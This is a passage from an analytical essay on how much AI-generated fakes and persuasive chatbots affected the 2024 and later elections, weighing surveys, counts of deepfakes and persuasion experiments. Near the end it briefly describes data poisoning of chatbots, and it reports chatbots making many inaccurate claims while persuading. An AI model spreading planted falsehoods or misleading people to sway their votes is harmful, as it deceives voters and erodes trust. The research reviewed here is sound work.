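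The European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024) combined material from EU agencies, national authorities, fact-checkers, platforms and the parties themselves. On the information then available, the Commission knew of no major operation capable of disrupting the European elections. In May, disinformation about the EU made up 15% of all the disinformation that the European Digital Media Observatory detected, the highest level since it began monitoring. But AI-made content made up about 4% of what fact-checkers examined in the weeks before the vote, slightly less than in earlier months. This finding deserves some weight because Jourová, who oversaw the review, had publicly predicted heavy attacks and had no obvious interest in playing them down.

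The Commission's evidence also shows that asking parties whether they used AI reveals little. Most of the parties it surveyed said or implied that they had not used AI in their campaign material, and only one, from the Netherlands, confirmed that it had. But outside researchers had collected 131 unlabelled AI items that parties had shared. Italy's Lega promoted its images as adverts that reached an estimated 3 million Meta users.

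For *The GenAI Factor at the Ballot Box*, a review for the Kofi Annan Foundation, Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón (2024) asked researchers in eight EU countries how much generative AI had been used, by whom and why. They reported no significant and widespread use, but said nobody could be sure of the exact level because even the platforms struggle to identify AI-generated material. Most of what they found was easy to recognise, such as political parties' images of migrants and idealised families. In France, the organisation AI Forensics had three people review each suspect image with detection software, and its head of research said even this gave no "final answer".

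These findings all support the claim that AI fakes were scarce, but they are less independent than they look. Each depends on what fact-checkers and researchers could recognise, so a convincing fake that nobody caught would be missing from all of them.

### Different units, different impressions

Some organisations made AI sound much more important, mostly because they were counting other things.

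| Who counted | What counted as one | Total |
|---|---|---|
| CETaS | A confirmed AI fake that spread widely during the campaigns | 27 in the UK, European and French elections |
| DGAP | An AI incident found in French news articles | 14 between 1 January and 12 July 2024 |
| European Commission | An unlabelled AI item shared by a political party | 131 around the European elections |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | A disinformation campaign, network of bots or case of harassment that used AI | 102 in 41 of 151 elections, 2023–24 |

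DGAP seems to contradict CETaS by calling AI a "significant force" in France's elections, but it did not try to show that any of its 14 incidents changed a vote. It covered more than six months and included parodies and candidates who had altered their own photographs. Another researcher could have described the same incidents as "modest".

The Canadian analysts included an election if they knew of one case in the preceding year, even if few people had seen the content. They also counted the 2024 European election as 27 elections, one for each member state. Their 102 cases consist of 60 disinformation campaigns, 36 bot networks and six cases of harassment, and a single campaign may contain hundreds of posts. They thought most foreign AI-made content gains little visibility, and put the chance that AI-enabled activity would fundamentally undermine Canada's next general election at roughly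 10 to 30%.

Investigators who use the same unit can still disagree. Recorded Future (2024), a security company that sells intelligence on such threats, collected 82 deepfakes and wrote of "tangible impacts on election outcomes". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Its comparison of deepfakes with cheap fakes, which people make by ordinary editing or by taking real footage out of context, is more informative than either total. The paper cited a record of the 2024 US election in which cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI content.

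### The study of the US election

CETaS tried to fill part of the gap about audiences in its November 2024 paper on the US presidential election. According to Gilbert + Tobin, CETaS commissioned an analysis of how three of the best-known deepfakes had spread. CETaS found far more viral AI disinformation in that election than in the earlier votes, though still a moderate amount.

One deepfake was a parody video of Harris. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent Americans with right-leaning views, and none showed signs of being a bot. Sharing peaked after Elon Musk, who had publicly backed Donald Trump, reposted it. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Its ten most influential sharers included three news organisations and a fact-checking organisation. They clearly described it as fake, but their coverage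 seems to have spread it further.

The Harris video fits Stockwell's account of partisans passing material to one another. The agent video fits it less well, because news organisations reach people of all political views, including undecided voters, though those people learned that the video was fake when they saw it. CETaS concluded that such material had probably reinforced existing beliefs, but although it had tracked who shared the videos, it had no record of how viewers voted.

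A survey from the same campaign appears to show a much larger effect. Gilbert + Tobin report that 48% of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. The figure seems to come from the security company McAfee. But Fox Business' *Nearly 50% of voters said deepfakes had some influence on election decision* reports that 63% of respondents had seen a political deepfake in the previous 60 days, and that 48% of them reported some influence. That would be about 30% of everyone surveyed.

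Thirty per cent would still be enormous if it meant changed votes, but the question was about "some influence". A Democrat who realised that a fake of Harris was fake and became more determined to vote for her could truthfully have answered yes, as could a voter whom the same fake had turned against her.

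## Were the warnings wrong, early or about the wrong harm?

Researchers who agree that AI fakes had little effect on the 2024 results disagree about why. Some think the warnings overestimated what any propaganda can do. Others credit the safeguards that companies and governments introduced, or think the technology was still a few years from being dangerous. Others say the forecasters focused on election results, when the damage was to trust and to the people depicted in the fakes. These views are partly compatible, since someone could think, for example, that the warnings exaggerated the danger of deepfakes and underestimated that of chatbots.

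### Scarce attention and settled voters

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue in detail that the warnings were overstated. They break the fear of a flood of AI misinformation into three premises: that generative AI helps people produce falsehoods more than it helps them produce reliable information, that the falsehoods reach an audience, and that the audience finds them persuasive. They grant the first for the sake of argument and think the main obstacle is reaching an audience, because voters have limited time and a fake clip of a politician competes with entertainment and every other campaign message.

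Simon and Altay also argue that demand matters more than supply. People who consume a lot of misinformation mostly look for it because it suits what they already believe. They can find plenty without AI, and simple fakes are easy to make. Extra supply changes little unless some demand had gone unmet. Simon and Altay make an exception for places where little other information circulates. That fits Stockwell's concern about local elections, where there are fewer other stories to compete with a false one.

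The claim that voters are hard to persuade rests on field experiments, in which researchers randomly decide which real voters a campaign will contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 of these from the US and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate, as they did in nine new experiments they ran. Simon and Altay cite another study that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months and found only small differences in turnout.

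In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues instead removed political adverts from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. They chose these users at random from a sample of 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They detected no effect on turnout, how people felt about the candidates or whether people saw the election as legitimate.

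If 754 adverts barely move a voter, one fake clip probably won't either, though adverts are an imperfect stand-in for deepfakes. Voters know who paid for an advert and discount it accordingly, whereas a recording of a candidate plotting fraud would be important news if it were real. Allcott and colleagues also found that parties aimed most presidential adverts at their own supporters, often to raise money, so removing adverts is a weak test of whether they can win over opponents.

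An average effect of zero can also hide larger effects on some voters. Kalla and Broockman describe a canvassing group, Working America, that ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting would have. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* similarly argues that social media research on average effects neglects the groups a campaign targets.

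Still, Simon and Altay's explanation has an advantage over the others because they published their doubts in 2023, before any of the three elections, and so did not fit the theory to the results.

### Whether safeguards held misuse down

In their paper for the Munich Security Conference (2024), Carr and Köhler gave four reasons why AI disinformation had little effect: voters' preferences were firm, the technology was immature, governments and companies had introduced new rules, and campaigners were reluctant to risk their reputations by using AI deceptively.

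The best-known company measure is the AI Elections Accord, which OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and others signed at the conference in February 2024. The New Republic lists its seven goals as prevention, provenance (showing where a piece of content came from), detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. Many of the companies planned to block certain prompts, label AI-made posts and watermark what their tools produced. Carr and Köhler thought these efforts were still patchy but had probably made effective deception harder.

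A low level of misuse cannot show that they were right. Meta found that AI made up less than 1% of fact-checked misinformation, which is what one would expect if its safeguards worked or if few people had tried to misuse AI. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many people asked an AI tool for a deceptive picture of a candidate, how often it refused, and how many of those refused gave up instead of using another tool. The companies could supply the first two numbers. Carr and Köhler give none of them and say only that the penalties for the New Hampshire robocall might deter imitators. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, judged that most American state laws against deepfakes were so new that their deterrent effect was nearly impossible to measure. A federal court had already struck down California's 2024 attempt at a ban.

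EU rules may have discouraged some people from misusing AI, but platforms applied them loosely, so they are unlikely to be the main reason AI caused little disruption in the summer's elections. The Digital Services Act required platforms to label AI-generated content, yet Democracy Reporting International's *Will you spot AI content in the next election campaign?* found that much of the AI content in the 2024 European elections carried no label. The AI Act, which Carr and Köhler also mention, entered into force only in August 2024, after all three elections.

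R Street credits voters' scepticism about what they saw online. This is plausible, but extra suspicion may do more harm than good. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were already good at recognising false news but too ready to doubt true news.

### Chatbots that argue back

Most of the AI material in the 2024 campaigns was text, images, audio or video. A chatbot can also answer a voter's objections, and experiments on such conversations provide the strongest evidence that the warnings were merely early.

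In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign adverts. They estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to take part, against $100 by ordinary campaigning. But they saw no substantial threat yet, because a campaign could reach far more people with adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models changed political attitudes more than campaign adverts did.

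Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences between candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of them, then rated their preference again. Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. The effect was about four times that of adverts in earlier US elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of it remained a month later.

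The effects were larger elsewhere. Smithsonian Magazine reports an average shift of about ten points in Canada and Poland, where the samples were about 1,500 and 2,100 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The largest effect was among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. This may be because Americans already knew what they thought of Trump, while few people had a settled view on psychedelics.

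These points measure how far people's ratings moved, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. Many people's ratings could move slightly without anyone changing their vote.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. The average effect was 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had started out opposed. Conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Between 36 and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

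The chatbots persuaded people by making many checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which suggests that the 2023 warnings about personalised persuasion were wrong about the mechanism, even if persuasive chatbots were a real danger. In the most persuasive settings, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. However, the falsehoods don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive, since telling a model to invent facts had no such effect.

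For a later set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

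Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. So a chatbot would help a campaign much more in the final week than in the previous autumn.

### From paid volunteers to real campaigns

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part. Those in Lin's also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters will talk to a party's chatbot for that long without being paid, and those who do may already support the party. Opponents would also attack such a chatbot as biased, which could make it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct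 people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was biased.

Many British voters were already starting conversations about politics with chatbots of their own accord in 2024. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people and estimated that 13% of eligible UK voters, about 6 million people, had used a chatbot in the week before the election to look for information relevant to their choice. CETaS could not have seen these conversations, because they were private and it counted public posts.

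The chatbots' answers were probably harmless. In trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. That finding applies to chatbots designed to inform. Hackenburg and colleagues found that much changes when someone instructs the same kind of system to persuade. They also trained a small, freely available model to be at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so a company's refusal to allow political persuasion would not stop a determined operator.

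### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, revisited the threat in November 2025, after a year with more than 100 national elections. He described AI-enabled financial scams, attempts to affect results by reducing turnout, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. Some political parties' own conduct had made matters worse, as had data poisoning, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to pick up and repeat. Data poisoning could get around the shortage of attention because voters would encounter the false material in answers to their own questions.

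One threat on CETaS's May 2024 timeline was a false claim that a candidate had withdrawn. Ireland had a clear case of this in October 2025, shortly before its presidential vote. An AI-generated imitation of a news bulletin from the broadcaster RTÉ circulated on Facebook and YouTube, falsely reporting that Catherine Connolly had left the race, that the election was off and that her rival, Heather Humphreys, had won. The Irish Examiner's *Who's behind the Catherine Connolly deepfake video, and why?* called it the country's first sophisticated electoral deepfake and suggested that it might have been a sales demonstration by somebody who makes deepfakes for a living. ISD found that platforms had failed to enforce their own election rules during the campaign.

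Connolly won even though the fake that targeted her was better than most from 2024 and the platforms' defences were poor. The fake may have kept some of her supporters at home, and a closer contest might have ended differently. The Week's *Believe it when AI see it* reported that deepfakes also disrupted the Dutch election that week, and that political parties and candidates are now among those making them.

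Hendrix (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people were using chatbots to find and create information about elections. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Their experiments suggest that this use of AI would be the most effective, but reports that a campaign has adopted a tool are not evidence that the tool won votes.

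### Trust, candidates and the alarm itself

Margetts, writing about the UK election, thought the most worrying sign of an AI effect came from the hype about AI. In the Turing Institute survey she cited, about 6% of respondents recalled a political deepfake, but over 90% worried about distrust or manipulation. Most respondents also knew what a deepfake was. Sippy and colleagues contrast this with a global survey from 2022, in which 71% did not, and suggest that well-publicised fakes of politicians and celebrities such as Taylor Swift explain the change.

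The survey doesn't show that the fear of deepfakes reduced people's trust in anything. Showing this would require an experiment in which some people read warnings about AI and others don't, or a survey that follows the same people over time.

Farooq, van den Hoogen and colleagues (2025) ran a survey of that second kind for *Generative AI Generating Concerns*, questioning 2,929 people in the Netherlands, Germany and Poland three times around the 2024 European elections. Those who reported seeing more AI-made election content were more concerned about the threat to democracy. People who reported exposure to AI disinformation were slightly less confident that the election was fair and slightly less satisfied with democracy in the EU, but those who reported seeing more AI-made content in general were more confident and more satisfied.

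The researchers could record only what people believed they had seen. Somebody who already distrusts the EU may be quicker to decide that a hostile post is AI disinformation, in which case the distrust came before the reported exposure. Reported exposure peaked just before the vote. The researchers take this as a sign of strategic timing, but people may have been paying more attention to politics by then. The safest conclusion is that any damage to trust was modest.

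Margetts cites a survey in which 58% of Britons said they almost never trust politicians to tell the truth in a tight corner, up 19 points since 2020. Much of that rise must have had causes other than AI, including politicians' own false claims. Margetts thinks the danger is that people will stop believing any political information, even the date and rules of an election.

People have already suspected genuine material of being fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim during the 2024 US campaign that photographs of a large crowd greeting Harris were AI fakes, although thousands of people had been there. The claim followed months of warnings about AI deception, which probably made it easier to believe. Simon and Altay add that focusing on AI distracts from older threats, such as laws that stop people voting and attacks on politicians, journalists and election officials.

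The evidence of harm to candidates is more direct, because the women in the pornographic deepfakes of 2024 described how the images had affected them. This danger was well known before the elections. Carr and Köhler, citing a 2019 study, estimate that non-consensual sexual images of women make up 90% of all deepfakes. Margetts reports that 77% of women are uncomfortable expressing political opinions online. She also reports that female candidates in the May 2024 local elections said threats against them had got worse, although it was unclear whether AI had produced any of the abuse. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that CETaS's review of 2024 found AI content had amplified conspiracy theories, which is again a harm to public debate.

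### Where the explanations make different predictions

All four explanations fit the summer of 2024, so only later elections can separate them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings were overstated | Fakes and political chatbots multiply, but experiments on real voters keep finding effects close to zero | A trial in a real campaign in which AI changes turnout or votes by several points |
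| Safeguards worked | Misuse and its effects grow where platforms drop their rules or people move to tools without any | Enforcement weakens and nothing gets worse |
| The warnings were early | Effects on votes grow as more people discuss politics with chatbots | Such conversations become common and results still show no effect |
| The warnings named the wrong harm | Trust falls and candidates leave politics, even where the same side would have won anyway | Trust and candidate numbers hold up despite more fakes and more warnings |

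The Irish case is slight evidence against the view that safeguards kept AI from changing election results, because the safeguards failed there and Connolly still won. It provides little evidence about chatbots, because the fake was a video.

Those who think the warnings were overstated and those who think they were early disagree less than it seems. Simon and Altay accept that a conversation with a chatbot can change someone's mind, but doubt that many people will have such conversations unless somebody pays them. Suppose a campaign offers a chatbot to 100,000 voters, and 5% of those who use it change their vote. If 2% take up the offer, the campaign gains 100 votes. If 20% do, it gains 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, but a campaign could measure the real ones by offering the chatbot to a random half of the voters in a district and comparing the two halves, counting everyone who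 received the offer, whether or not they replied.
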